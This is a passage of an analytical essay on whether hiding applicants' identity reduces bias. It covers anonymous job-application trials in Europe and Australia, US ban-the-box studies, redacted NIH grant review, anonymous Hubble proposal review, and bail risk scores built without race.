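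Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007), in *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, compared these two districts with a third that kept the normal procedure. Their data cover 109 openings and 3,529 applicants, 1,408 of them in the anonymous districts. Under the normal procedure, women were 6.0 percentage points less likely to be offered an interview than men with similar credentials, and applicants of non-Western origin were 8.9 points less likely than those of Swedish origin. In the anonymous districts, neither gap was distinguishable from zero. The estimated benefit of anonymity was 8.8 points for women (standard error 3.4) and 8.4 points for non-Western applicants (standard error 4.1). These effects are large because only about one applicant in five gets an interview.

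The pattern was different for job offers, where anonymity was associated with a gain of 6.7 points for women (standard error 2.1) and no gain for non-Western applicants (−0.3, standard error 2.0). Managers may have put off discriminating by origin until they met the applicants. But the data included only 167 job offers, so a moderate benefit for non-Western applicants could easily have gone undetected.

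The study did not assign districts at random. The comparison district, Gunnared, had far more foreign-born residents than the other two, and its personnel department disliked anonymous applications because it thought they would hinder its own efforts to hire a more diverse staff. The results for women give a stronger reason to doubt the comparison. Among people interviewed in Gunnared, women were 15.7 points less likely than men to be offered the job. In the anonymous districts women did better than men, a difference of 24.1 points from the gap in Gunnared, even though managers in all three districts could see the candidates at interview. If Gunnared's managers had invited only the strongest women, those women should have done better at interview, not worse. A likelier explanation is that managers in the anonymous districts were already more favourable to women. If so, the study overstates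 how much the forms helped women, including in getting interviews. Åslund and Nordström Skans advise caution with the figures for interviewees, but they don't draw this conclusion.

With the anonymous forms, managers also gave more weight to whether applicants had the type of education named in the advertisement, presumably because there was no application letter to form an impression from.

### France, where it hurt minority candidates

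After the riots of 2005, France passed a law requiring firms with more than fifty employees to recruit from anonymous résumés, but never issued the regulations needed to enforce it. In 2009 the government started a voluntary trial instead. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluates that trial.

J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* describes an experiment with anonymous résumés. The public employment service invited larger firms that had asked it to pre-select candidates, and 1,005 of them (62%) agreed to take part. For each job, an agent chose a pool of suitable applicants. A lottery then decided whether the firm received their résumés complete or without the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children. The researchers followed 1,268 applicants for 598 jobs.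 They counted as minority candidates those who were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in an officially deprived neighbourhood.

Minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview when résumés were complete, and 13 points less likely when they were anonymous. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points. According to *Anonymous CVs don't work*, a report on the trial in the newspaper The Connexion, minority candidates' chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while everyone else's rose from one in eight to one in six. Firms held about as many interviews as before, so interviews shifted from minority candidates to others.

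Firms that could see names interviewed minority candidates slightly less often than others. When recruiters had only the rest of the résumé to judge by, the gap was 13 points. Knowing who the candidates were had therefore helped minorities by about ten points, even though the smaller gap looks like mild discrimination on its own.

Behaghel and colleagues give two reasons, the first being that the firms had volunteered. Among firms using ordinary résumés, those that joined the trial interviewed and hired more minority candidates than those that declined. A firm that wanted to avoid such candidates had good reason to decline, so the trial mostly tested anonymity on employers who were already well disposed toward them.

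The second reason is that redaction removes context. Gaps in employment were more common among the minority applicants, and participating firms gave these gaps less weight when they knew the applicant's background. If a résumé shows two years without work, a recruiter who knows that the applicant is an immigrant from a poor suburb can attribute part of the gap to the job market, since the 2009 unemployment rate in France was 15% for immigrants and 8% for non-immigrants. A recruiter can't make this adjustment when the top of the page is missing. As with race in the earlier example of the insurer and the red cars, the sensitive attribute was correcting for a misleading input, and redaction removed the correction.

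These explanations are compatible, because firms that wanted to be fair to minority candidates made allowances for them, which required knowing who they were. But the explanations have different implications for a compulsory scheme. Such a scheme would include firms that discriminate, and anonymity would stop them from doing so. It would not restore the missing context, however, so applicants with broken work histories could still lose out at firms that used to make allowances.

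*Anonymous job applications in Europe* (Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann, 2012) reports that the same redaction in the same firms also brought women more invitations, at least where they were competing with men. In about half of the vacancies, all the candidates were of one sex. Recruiters also tended to favour people like themselves, and anonymity stopped this.

The French government dropped the policy in 2015, partly because of these results. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* points out that a compulsory rule might have worked differently and that nobody had tested one.

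### A compulsory version in Helsinki

Helsinki later came closer to such a test. From February to December 2020, the city required anonymous screening for 13 job titles, including secretaries and youth workers. Managers could not see an applicant's name, address, age, language skills or place of study until they had chosen whom to interview. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023) compares these jobs with the city's other jobs, before and during the pilot. Relative to applicants with Finnish names, those with foreign-sounding names became about 5 percentage points more likely to get an interview, and their chance of being hired rose by at least as much. Women's chances did not change detectably.

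These effects look too large. The records confirm anonymous screening in only 44 of the 99 openings. If anonymity caused the whole 5-point effect, its effect in those 44 must have been roughly 11 points, yet the gap it was supposed to close was only 4 points (interview rates of 4% and 8%). The hiring result is also hard to interpret because recorded hires in the pilot's job titles fell from 4.3% of applicants to 2.2%, partly because there were more applicants per job and partly because managers often failed to record whom they had hired. When everyone's chances halve, a gap in percentage points tends to halve too, even if managers are just as biased. The pilot is decent evidence that compulsory anonymity need not hurt minority applicants, but it doesn't reliably show how much anonymity helps them.

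In 2021 the city made anonymous screening optional. The managers who chose it were younger and more likely to be men and Finnish speakers. While it was compulsory, managers' characteristics had not predicted its use. So the option attracted a particular kind of manager, as Behaghel and colleagues suspected of the French firms. Nobody measured whether these managers were more or less inclined to discriminate.

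### Germany and the three starting points

Germany's trial began in November 2010, after a study found that applicants with Turkish-sounding names were 14 percentage points less likely to get an interview than similar applicants with German-sounding names. Eight organisations volunteered, including four international companies and three public administrations. They hid each applicant's name, contact details, sex, nationality, date and place of birth, disability, marital status and photograph. They also showed the length of each job instead of its dates, which would have revealed the applicant's age.

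Krause and colleagues analysed nine hiring processes, each with between 27 and 809 anonymous applications. In nearly all of them, women and migrants were about as likely to be invited as comparable men and natives. Anonymity was not randomly assigned, so the team estimated its effect by comparing these applications with named ones from the previous year's applicants or from people applying for similar jobs.

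The effect of anonymous applications depended on how employers had been treating applicants. Anonymity removed a penalty where employers had been discriminating, did nothing where they had been treating everyone alike, and removed an advantage where they had been favouring women or migrants. The logic is sound, and Rinne's review, *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, accordingly recommends finding out which of these conditions exists before introducing anonymous applications.

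The German numbers hardly support the sorting, though. Whether anonymity helped women depends on how the change in their chances compares with the change in men's, but Krause and colleagues often rely on the change for women alone. In one process they offer as an example of ending discrimination against women, women's invitation rate rose by 9 percentage points, but men's rose by 15. In another, their example of ending affirmative action for migrants, migrants' chances fell under anonymity only because everyone's did. In one of the two comparison groups for that process, migrants with named applications had been 12 percentage points less likely than natives to get an invitation.

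The paper's tables include twenty estimates of the right comparison. Only one is more than two standard errors from zero, which is about what chance alone would produce. That estimate is a loss of 8.6 points for women relative to men (standard error 4.1), at an organisation where women had been 9.3 points ahead the year before.

The trial was more informative about practicalities. A standard form without the sensitive questions worked well, while blacking out finished applications was slow and led to mistakes. Of the applicants who used the form and answered a survey, 48% preferred it and 31% preferred an ordinary application.

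### Australia, where the help was the bias

The Australian government's behavioural economics team ran the cleanest of these trials, the one Sommers contrasted with the orchestra study. For *Going blind to see more clearly*, Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017) recruited more than 2,100 public servants from 14 agencies. Each read the same 16 invented CVs for a fairly senior post and picked a shortlist of five. One of the three groups saw candidates identified only by number. The other two saw names, and their CVs differed only in each candidate's gender, so that Gary Richards in one set was Wendy Richards in the other. Three surnames suggested Indian, Chinese or Middle Eastern origin, and a ticked box identified one candidate as Indigenous.

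This is a counterfactual test on human judges. The CVs were the same in all three groups, so any difference in shortlisting must come from the name or the box. A woman's name made a CV 2.9% more likely to be shortlisted than the anonymous version, and a man's name made it 3.2% less likely. Both effects are statistically significant but very small. A CV's average chance of being shortlisted was 5 in 16 (31%), so a relative increase of 2.9% is about 0.9 percentage points.

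The effects for minority candidates were larger but less certain. Showing names increased shortlisting by 5.8% for minority men and 8.6% for minority women. The only statistically significant result for an individual minority candidate was a 22.2% increase for the Indigenous woman, and it rests on a single CV. Male reviewers favoured minority candidates more than female reviewers did. Human resources staff were 41.4% more likely to shortlist minority women when they could identify them. This could reflect training or conviction, or their experience in recruitment could have helped them guess the study's purpose.

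Hiscox and colleagues asked participants afterwards what they thought the exercise was about, and excluding the few who had guessed did not change the results. A survey also found that volunteers' attitudes to diversity matched those of colleagues at the same level. Neither check removes the main weakness, which is that the job was imaginary, so participants could favour disadvantaged candidates without having to work with them. An earlier Australian experiment, which sent fake CVs to real employers for entry-level jobs, found discrimination against ethnic minorities, though in a different part of the labour market.

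If the Australian result is right, it differs in kind from the French one. The French recruiters used a candidate's background partly to interpret other parts of the résumé, so hiding it made them misread those parts. The Australian reviewers gave a small bonus for the identity itself, and redaction stopped sex and ethnicity from influencing the shortlist, as it is meant to. The foreword warns that this could set back diversity, since women held only 43% of the most senior posts. Redaction succeeded if the aim is to keep sex out of hiring decisions, but not if the aim is to have more women in senior posts, although on these figures the loss from anonymity would be less than one shortlisting per hundred applications.

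### People who don't apply

All these trials measure outcomes for people who have already applied, but anonymity can also change who applies. In Helsinki, openings advertised as anonymous attracted more applications, and the share from women rose by about 6 percentage points. The share from people with foreign-sounding names, whom the policy was meant to help, did not rise and may have fallen.

*Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) describes an online hiring experiment with American participants. Some played recruiters and earned money by hiring people who had done well on a short coding test. Others took the test and then chose between applying and accepting a sure payment. The résumés listed education, favourite subject and a sample of the test score, and half the recruiters also saw sex and age. Those recruiters were less likely to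 hire a woman than another candidate with the same résumé.

Women were more willing to apply when the résumé was blind, while men were equally willing either way. Everyone was then rejected, and blind rejections discouraged women and older people from applying again more than rejections from recruiters who had seen their sex and age. A woman who is rejected blind cannot blame the recruiter's prejudice, as she could after an ordinary rejection, so her own ability becomes the most likely explanation. This reduced the initial gain in applications, but the researchers estimate that the people hired blind still included at least as many women and older people and were no less skilled.

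The stakes in the online study were small, and being rejected by a stranger there is not much like being rejected by an employer. But a preference for hiding one's name also exists in real job markets. The same paper describes a French application service that, in 2014 and 2015, let jobseekers choose whether recruiters would see their names at first. Only about 20% agreed to show them.

### Taking away the criminal-record question

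For years, many American job application forms had a box for applicants to tick if they had a criminal conviction. Many states and cities now have "ban the box" laws, which forbid the question on the initial form but let employers check for a record later. Supporters hoped the laws would help people with convictions get past the initial screening. They also hoped to narrow the racial gap in employment, because black men are much more likely than white men to have a record.

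Ban the box hides part of the applicant's history but leaves the name, which often suggests the applicant's race, whereas the European trials hid who the applicant was and left the history. Kanninen and colleagues mention the general danger that an employer who can no longer see a fact they used as a signal of productivity may fall back on a less informative signal.

The mechanism is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose an employer calls back 20% of applicants without a record and 10% of applicants with one, and treats black and white applicants alike. A third of the black applicants have a record, compared with a tenth of the white ones. Then a law removes the question. The employer still wants to avoid people with records, so he estimates the chance of a record from what he can see, including race, and adjusts his callbacks to match. If his estimates are accurate, the rates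 change like this:

| Applicant | Record visible | Record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no record | 20% | 16.7% |
| Black, record | 10% | 16.7% |
| White, no record | 20% | 19% |
| White, record | 10% | 19% |

Race had no influence of its own before the law removed criminal records from applications, but it is now the only thing that distinguishes these applicants. Black applicants without records are worse off as a result. Applicants with records are better off, and the white applicants among them gain the most.

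If the employer guesses accurately, the average callback rates for the two races stay at 16.7% and 19%. This follows from the identity that Lindholm and colleagues give for insurance prices, since the employer is again averaging over a fact he cannot see. His guesses redistribute callbacks within each race without changing the gap between races. Black applicants could still lose as a group if the employer overestimated how many of them have records, or if he used a cut-off. For example, rejecting anyone whose estimated chance of a record is above 25% would exclude every black applicant here.

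### What the paired applications found

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested the effect of ban-the-box laws by sending about 15,000 fictitious online job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after both places adopted them. The applicants were all young men, in pairs with one distinctively black name and one distinctively white name. The researchers randomly varied whether each applicant had a felony conviction.

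Employers that asked about criminal records on their application forms were 63% more likely to call an applicant without a conviction than one with a conviction. These employers called white applicants 7% more often than similar black applicants before the law made them remove the question, and 43% more often afterward.

Accurate guessing cannot easily explain a jump of that size. With the 63% figure and the shares from the example above (a third and a tenth), the gap should have grown from 7% to about 18% if employers simply averaged over the missing record. The first share is realistic, as *The Growth, Scope, and Spatial Distribution of People With Felony Records in the United States* (Shannon, Uggen and colleagues, 2017) estimates that a third of black men had a felony conviction in 2010. To reach 43% by averaging, employers would have to believe that about 65% of black applicants and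 no white applicants had a conviction. Agan and Starr think employers acted on an exaggerated impression of a real difference. A cut-off rule could produce the same numbers without such extreme beliefs.

The experiment measured callbacks rather than hires, and only for young men applying online for low-skilled jobs in two places. It also gave black and white applicants convictions at the same rate. This isolates the employer's reaction to the name but does not show how the law affected real applicants, whose conviction rates differ by race. An employer who calls back more people with convictions might help black men as a group while still treating each of them worse than a white man with the same record.

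### The dispute over employment

In *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, Doleac and Hansen (2020) used a large government household survey to compare employment in places that adopted ban-the-box laws at different times. The laws were associated with a fall of 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%, in the probability that a young black man without a college degree had a job. An earlier version of the paper also reported a fall of 2.3 points for young Hispanic men without degrees.

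This finding is more serious than a gap in callbacks, because it would mean that the group the laws were supposed to help ended up with less work. It is also harder to believe, because many of the laws in the study covered only public employers, which account for a minority of jobs. For the whole group's employment to drop by 3.4 points, the effect on those employers would have to be enormous, or private firms would have to have changed their forms too, as some large companies did voluntarily. The survey also doesn't record who has a conviction, so it cannot show whether men with clean histories lost out, as the mechanism implies.

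In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2024) reexamined the data and found that some laws had been miscoded. Correcting the errors barely changed the estimates from the original survey. But in the American Community Survey, which has a far larger sample, the corrected estimates showed no detectable effect on employment. The difference between the two surveys was statistically significant, and Burton and Wasser could not fully explain it. The original result therefore deserves much less confidence than it had.

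Studies also disagree about whether ban-the-box laws help the people they were written for. *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (Craigie, 2020) found that the laws raised the probability of public employment by about 30% for people with convictions, and found no sign that employers had begun to discriminate against young minority men. Shoag and Veuger found that employment rose by as much as 4% among residents of high-crime neighbourhoods, where many people have records. They also found that employers asked for more experience in job advertisements after the laws came in, which is another way to replace the missing information about records and does not explicitly refer to race. *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* (Rose, 2021) followed people with records in Seattle and found a negligible effect on their employment and earnings. One possible reason is that employers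 who care about records still check them before hiring.

There is good evidence that employers substitute race for criminal records at the first stage of hiring, but the evidence for later stages is weak. Agan and Starr found that the same employers changed how they treated black and white names after the criminal-record box was removed from applications, and none of the employment studies contradicts that. It is still unclear how many people lost or gained a job as a result.

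### What a test beforehand would have found

The Australian result depends almost entirely on the direction of the original bias, and so, as far as anyone can tell, does the interview result in Gothenburg. A name carried a bonus in Australia and a penalty in Gothenburg, and hiding it removed that effect. An employer can find out the direction in advance by giving managers the same CVs under different names, as Hiscox and colleagues did. The difference in how managers treat those CVs roughly predicts what anonymity will change.

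That test would have given false reassurance about ban the box. While employers could see criminal records, an audit that swapped white names for black ones would have found a racial gap of only 7%. The gap grew to 43% after the records were hidden, because employers substituted race for the missing information, so no test of the old procedure could have detected the increase.

In the French trial, the firms' goodwill determined the direction of the effect, but some of that goodwill showed only when a résumé had a weakness to excuse. A test that swapped names on résumés without weaknesses would have missed that part. To detect it, the tester would have to put both names on résumés with the same weakness, such as a two-year gap in work history.

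## Grant applications with the applicant's identity redacted

Recruiters mostly learn about an applicant's sex and origin from the name on a job application. Grant reviewers can also recognize the name and know what the applicant has discovered and who trained them. Hiding the name therefore also hides the applicant's reputation, which many reviewers regard as good evidence that a project will succeed.

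The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which distributes over $34 billion a year for research, explicitly asks reviewers to consider the applicant's identity. Its criteria for scientific merit include "investigators" and "environment". In 2011 Ginther and colleagues reported that black scientists were 55% as likely as white scientists to win NIH funding. An advisory group then recommended an experiment with anonymous applications. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

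### Twelve hundred applications, reviewed again

The researchers used applications for the NIH's main research grant, the R01, that the agency had reviewed in 2014 and 2015. Black scientists led 400 of them, nearly 80% of the R01 applications from black scientists in those years. White scientists led another 400, which the researchers matched to the first 400 on the preliminary score from the original review and on seven other features, including career stage, field and how much NIH money the institution received. They drew the last 400 at random from about 26,000 applications by white scientists.

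Contractor staff spent 2 to 8 hours per application deleting names, institutions and other identifying details, and colleagues spent another 2 to 4 hours checking the result. Six experienced NIH reviewers then scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), three reading the original and three the redacted version. Because each application was scored in both versions, differences in quality between the groups of applications cannot be mistaken for an effect of redaction.

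After scoring, reviewers guessed the applicant's race, which directly measured how often they could infer it. The orchestra studies had no such measure. Reviewers identified black applicants as black 58% of the time with the original applications and 28% of the time with the redacted ones. They identified white applicants as white 93% of the time before redaction and 87% after it.

Nakamura and colleagues also report that reviewers of redacted applications guessed race correctly 70% of the time overall. A reviewer who always answered "white" would have been right 67% of the time, so this accuracy does not show that redaction failed. By the measure used in the worked example of the employer and the school, the guesses explained 43% of the variance in race before redaction and 16% after it.

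### Whose scores moved

| Applicants | Original | Redacted | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 | +0.04 (0.06) |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 | +0.16 (0.06) |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.25 (0.06) |

Higher scores are worse. Redaction cut the gap between black applicants and matched white applicants from 0.23 to 0.12, and the gap with the random set from 0.37 to 0.16. In both cases, white applicants' scores got worse while black applicants' hardly changed.

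The evidence that the gap shrank at all is moderate. The team preregistered the matched comparison as its main test, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The 95% confidence interval runs from a gap 0.05 wider to one 0.29 narrower. The comparison with the random set was significant. Nakamura and colleagues argue that the agreement between the two comparisons matters more than which one was significant. That is reasonable, but both use the same 400 black applications, so the second is not an independent replication.

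The matched sets should have been comparable at the start, since their original NIH scores averaged 4.35 and 4.34. On re-review, the black set and the random white set each improved by about 0.2 points, while the matched white set improved by 0.45. The likely cause is regression to the mean. White applicants' scores averaged 3.94 in the original review, so many of the white applications chosen for scores near 4.35 had been unlucky with their reviewers the first time and had average luck the second. The 0.23-point gap therefore doesn't measure bias between equally good applications, although the change caused by redaction is unaffected.

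Hiding race did not improve black applicants' scores, as it should have if reviewers had been marking them down because of their race. White applicants' scores got worse, even though reviewers still took nearly all of them to be white. They probably lost the benefit of a known name or a prestigious institution, which Nakamura and colleagues call a halo effect. Reviewers' guesses fit this account. Other things being equal, reviewers who thought the institution received little NIH money gave scores 0.45 points worse, while those who thought the applicant was black gave scores 0.16 points better. Some reviewers may have given these better scores because they suspected the study's purpose and did not want to look prejudiced.

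An earlier counterfactual test had a similar result. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* (Taffe and Gilpin, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers put invented names, such as Greg Murphy or Darnell Washington, on grant applications and found "little to no race or gender bias". Invented scientists have no reputation, so the test isolates the effect of the name. Taffe and Gilpin object that the researchers did not systematically check whether reviewers had noticed the deception.

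The editors' summary published with the paper calls the result "unconscious bias", but Nakamura and colleagues write that there is little evidence of bias based on race as such. They add that reputation, scientific networks and institutional prestige are closely tied to race and tend to favour white scientists. These factors are therefore proxies for race, but the NIH also asks reviewers to judge them.

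In *Blinding peer review*, Taffe (2021) concludes that anonymity would not be enough to close the funding gap, and that the NIH should use more direct remedies. He also notes that the experiment left out the panel discussion that normally follows the first scores. Reviewers handled about three applications each, compared with about eight in ordinary NIH review, so any bias in how they rank applications against each other had less chance to affect the results.

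### Did redaction damage the applications?

The table has another possible explanation. Suppose redaction made every application 0.16 points worse by leaving gaps in it, but also removed a 0.12-point penalty from black applicants. Black applicants' scores would then worsen by 0.04 and matched white applicants' by 0.16, as observed. The inference that no penalty was removed therefore assumes that redaction did little damage to applications in general.

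Redaction may have damaged the applications. The applicants had written for reviewers who would know who they were, so a leading expert in a technique might have relied on their name instead of describing the method. Redaction would then have removed context, as it did from the French résumés. About 28% of those who reviewed redacted applications disagreed that anonymous review could be fair, thorough and competent.

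Damage of this kind would fade once applicants learned to write for anonymous review, whereas the loss of a halo would last. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Redaction hurt the random white applicants more than the matched ones, and fewer of the random applicants were at an early career stage (12% compared with 26%). But either effect could explain this, because established scientists have more reputation to lose and more reason to have relied on it when writing.

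*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment on 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference, which offers a partial check on redacting names from grant applications. Most papers had four reviewers, two of whom could see the authors' names and institutions. Average scores did not differ significantly between reviewers who could see this information and those who could not, so hiding it did no detectable overall harm.

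Seeing authors' names changed which papers reviewers favored. It multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 for one from a top university and 2.10 for one from a top company. These multipliers would raise a 50% chance of a positive recommendation to 62%, 61% and 68% respectively. The multiplier for papers with a female author was 0.78, which was not statistically significant.

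These figures probably overstate the favouritism somewhat. Tomkins and colleagues adjusted for each paper's quality using its blinded reviewers' scores, but the correlation between two such reviewers was only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers, some of the quality that the blinded reviewers missed will be counted as favouritism. Still, the experiment supports the halo explanation of the NIH result, since reputation mattered here even though nothing had been cut from the papers' text.

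### Hubble proposals written to be anonymous

The Space Telescope Science Institute, which allocates time on the Hubble telescope, adopted fully anonymous review in 2018. Berkowitz (2021), in *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction*, explains that applicants write the proposal without identifying themselves and describe the team's expertise in a separate document. Reviewers read that document only in a later round, when they can still downgrade a proposal. An impartial observer steps in if a panel starts to discuss the people instead of the science. Having applicants write anonymously avoids most of the damage that deleting text afterwards can do, and the separate document still lets reviewers give some weight to the team's record.

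Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, analysed 15,545 proposals over 16 rounds. After the institute began to hide identities, women's success rate rose by about 2 percentage points and men's did not change significantly. It looks as if redaction removed a penalty against women, the opposite of the NIH pattern, but the success rates would look the same if it had removed an advantage for men. Telescope time is limited and women led only 23% of the proposals, so a 2-point gain for women must lower men's rate by about 0.6 points. That is close to the 0.5-point drop that Johnson and Kirk estimate, and too small for their data to detect. The NIH scores are more useful for telling the two explanations apart because reviewers could give any number of applications a good score.

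The gap between men and women also began to narrow before the institute fully anonymised applications. Johnson and Kirk count five rounds as anonymised, but only the last was fully anonymous. In the other four, the institute took smaller steps, such as replacing the lead scientist's first name with an initial. Neill Reid of the institute told Berkowitz that "nothing changed" after such early steps. Yet the gap was 4.9 points in the 11 rounds before them and, according to *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), 2.9 points in those four rounds. It then fell to roughly one point under full anonymity. Either the partial measures worked better than Reid thought or the gap was already closing for other reasons. The same ESA paper finds that XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope that does not use anonymous review, has gender outcomes comparable to Hubble's under anonymous review.

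The change for newcomers is much larger. Before full anonymity, about 5% of successful lead scientists had never previously led a winning Hubble proposal. The share has since been around 30%, and in the 2025 round it was 41 of 136 (Watkins and Hamanowicz, 2025, *Hubble Cycle 33 Proposal Selection*). This fits the halo account well, because newcomers have the least reputation to lose. However, their share of winners may also have risen because more of them are applying. Jones's *HST Cycle 34*, a 2026 briefing for reviewers, lists "Enticing New Proposers" as an impact of the policy.

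The briefing also tells reviewers that the aim is to make the team's identity ambiguous, not to remove every clue. ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, also uses anonymous review. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) finds similar rankings there for proposals led by women and by men, though a small difference could go undetected in its data.

### Naming the author

Reviewers can sometimes identify the author of an anonymous text. In the NIH experiment, they named the applicant or research group correctly in 22% of redacted reviews, named the wrong one in 6%, and made no guess in the rest. Excluding the reviews with correct identifications barely changed the results. This is only mildly reassuring, because the exclusion also removes many of the best-known applicants, who had the most to lose from having their reputations hidden.

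Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, found similar rates at three computer science conferences. Between 10% and 26% of reviews correctly named an author. Reviewers who guessed were right 72% to 85% of the time, and experts guessed more often but not significantly more accurately. Because each paper had at least three reviewers, the share of papers for which at least one reviewer identified an author was higher, at 25%, 44% and 50% for the three conferences. At the conference that asked reviewers for their reasons, the most common clue was the paper's topic, which redaction cannot remove.

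At one of the conferences, the committee accepted 7% of the papers for which nobody guessed an author, 22% of those with a correct guess and 25% of those where every guess was wrong. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers tend to credit good work to people they know. Imagining a well-known author may instead make a paper seem better, in which case some of the bias toward well-known authors would survive anonymity and benefit papers by other people.

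Language models make it easier to guess an author's identity. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave two models a paper's title and abstract and a list of five possible authors, made up of the true author and four other researchers in the same area. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first 42% of the time and Llama 3-70B 40%. When the other four were random researchers, Qwen reached 69%.

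The models did about twice as well as chance, which is 20% when picking from five names. This is a fairer comparison than the one Gloire and Mitra emphasise, with twenty graduate researchers who managed only 11%, because a result worse than chance makes a poor baseline. When Gloire and Mitra let models name authors freely instead of choosing from a short list, the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse.

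On the other hand, both models date from 2024 and worked offline from an abstract. A reviewer can now give a whole paper to a far stronger model that searches the web, where the authors may already have posted a draft under their names. Anonymity is therefore weak protection against a reviewer who wants to know who wrote a paper. But reviewers of the original NIH applications saw the applicant's name and institution without having to look for them. Redaction can still prevent that information from influencing reviewers who don't try to find it.

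## Risk scores and advertising audiences built without the protected attribute

A risk score is a formula, so anyone who has the data can fit it once with race and once without, then compare which defendants each version would release and how many of them fail to return to court. Nobody can do this with a grant reviewer, because the reviewer's rule is in their head and can't be rerun with one fact removed.

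### Race in New York's bail data

American courts use risk scores to help decide which defendants to release before trial. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) surveyed eight common tools for policing, bail, sentencing and parole, and found that none uses race. Some designers also dropped education and employment because both correlate with race, while others kept these proxies. All eight tools use some measure of past crime.

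To see what leaving out race achieves, Yang and Dobbie used records of New York City arraignments from November 2008 to November 2013. They kept the 264,379 cases in which a black or white man went free before trial. Later, 16% of the black men and 10% of the white men missed a court date. Failure to appear in court was the only risk that New York judges could legally consider when they set bail. Their model has eleven inputs, chosen to resemble those of a widely used tool called the PSA: age, average income in the county of arrest, five facts about the current charge, three counts of earlier convictions, and the number of court dates previously missed.

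All eleven inputs correlate with race, but with a quarter of a million cases, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Property charges, for example, count as a correlate although 10% of white defendants and 9% of black defendants faced one. How well the inputs together predict race, and how much the model's weights change when race is left out, matter more.

When the model includes race, a black defendant's predicted risk is 3.5 percentage points higher than a white defendant's when their other inputs are the same. Yang and Dobbie call this the direct effect. When they leave race out, the model reproduces part of this difference through the other inputs, which they call the proxy effect. Ten extra years of age then lower the predicted risk by 2.8 points instead of 2.6. A drink-driving charge, which is three times as common among the white defendants, lowers it by 7.2 points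 instead of 6.4.

These shifts are small. Multiplying each one by the difference between the two groups' averages for that input, and adding the results, gives a proxy effect of about 0.4 points, roughly a tenth of the direct effect. This figure is approximate because the published weights are rounded. By the formula in the worked example of the employer and the school, it would mean that the eleven inputs explain only about a tenth of the variance in race.

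Yang and Dobbie then simulated a judge who releases the half of defendants with the lowest scores. They report the share of released defendants who are black, and the table shows the release rate for each group calculated from that share.

| Model | Black defendants released | White defendants released | Released defendants who missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 41.9% | 75.3% | 8.35% |
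| Race left out | 45.8% | 63.1% | 8.38% |
| Race included, then held constant | 46.4% | 61.3% | 8.40% |
| Fitted on white defendants only | 46.3% | 61.5% | 8.42% |

Leaving out race cuts the gap in release rates from 33 points to 17. The third model, which also removes the proxy effect, cuts it to 15. Leaving out race alone therefore achieves about 87% of the total reduction, and the proportion is similar when the simulated judge releases 70% or 90% of defendants.

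Yang and Dobbie call the proxy effects substantial and estimate that removing them would have freed another 3,500 black defendants across the city in five years. In the sample they analysed, the number is about 1,200 out of 132,000 releases. That matters to those defendants, but it is weak evidence that deletion fails. Deletion mostly worked in these data because a short list of charges and convictions predicts race poorly.

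Some critics of risk scores want designers to also drop every input that correlates with race. The US Parole Commission removed some of these from its own risk score, dropping employment, education, age and family characteristics as "heavily correlated with race" but keeping prior convictions. Yang and Dobbie could not simulate dropping every correlated input, since none would be left. Every defendant would have the same score, and the judge would have to choose at random whom to release. Black and white defendants would then go free at the same rate, but about 15% of those released would miss court instead of 8.4%.

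### Fitting with race, then holding it constant

The third row of the table uses a method from Pope and Sydnor's *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). The method is meant to remove proxy effects while keeping useful inputs such as zip codes and credit scores. Their test case was a federal programme that predicts how long people will claim unemployment benefit. Black, Smith and colleagues explain that claimants with a long predicted spell must take employment and training services early or lose their payments.

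The method trains the model with the attribute and hides it at decision time. Yang and Dobbie illustrate it with 100 hypothetical defendants, half of them black. Eighty percent of the black defendants have a criminal record, compared with 30% of the white defendants.

1. Fit the model with race as an input. The predicted risk of missing court is 3.8%, plus 54.1 points for a criminal record, plus 33.0 points for being black.
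2. Discard each person's race and enter the average for everyone. Half the defendants are black, so everyone gets half of the 33.0 points, or 16.5.
3. Score people on what remains. Anyone without a record has a predicted risk of 20.3%, and anyone with a record 74.4%.

A model trained without race gives scores of 11.1% to people without a criminal record and 81.8% to people with one. Removing race raises the weight on a record from 54.1 points to 70.7, just as the school's weight rose in the employer example. The average gap between black and white scores is 60 points with race, 35 without it and 27 with race held constant. The remaining 27 points come entirely from the difference in criminal records, and the method is designed to keep them.

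In the real New York data, the method barely reduces accuracy. Yang and Dobbie estimate that it would lead to 76 more missed court appearances across the city in five years than leaving race out. The loss is small partly because the model was not very accurate to begin with. It explains 4.5% of the variance in missed court dates with race and 4.3% without it.

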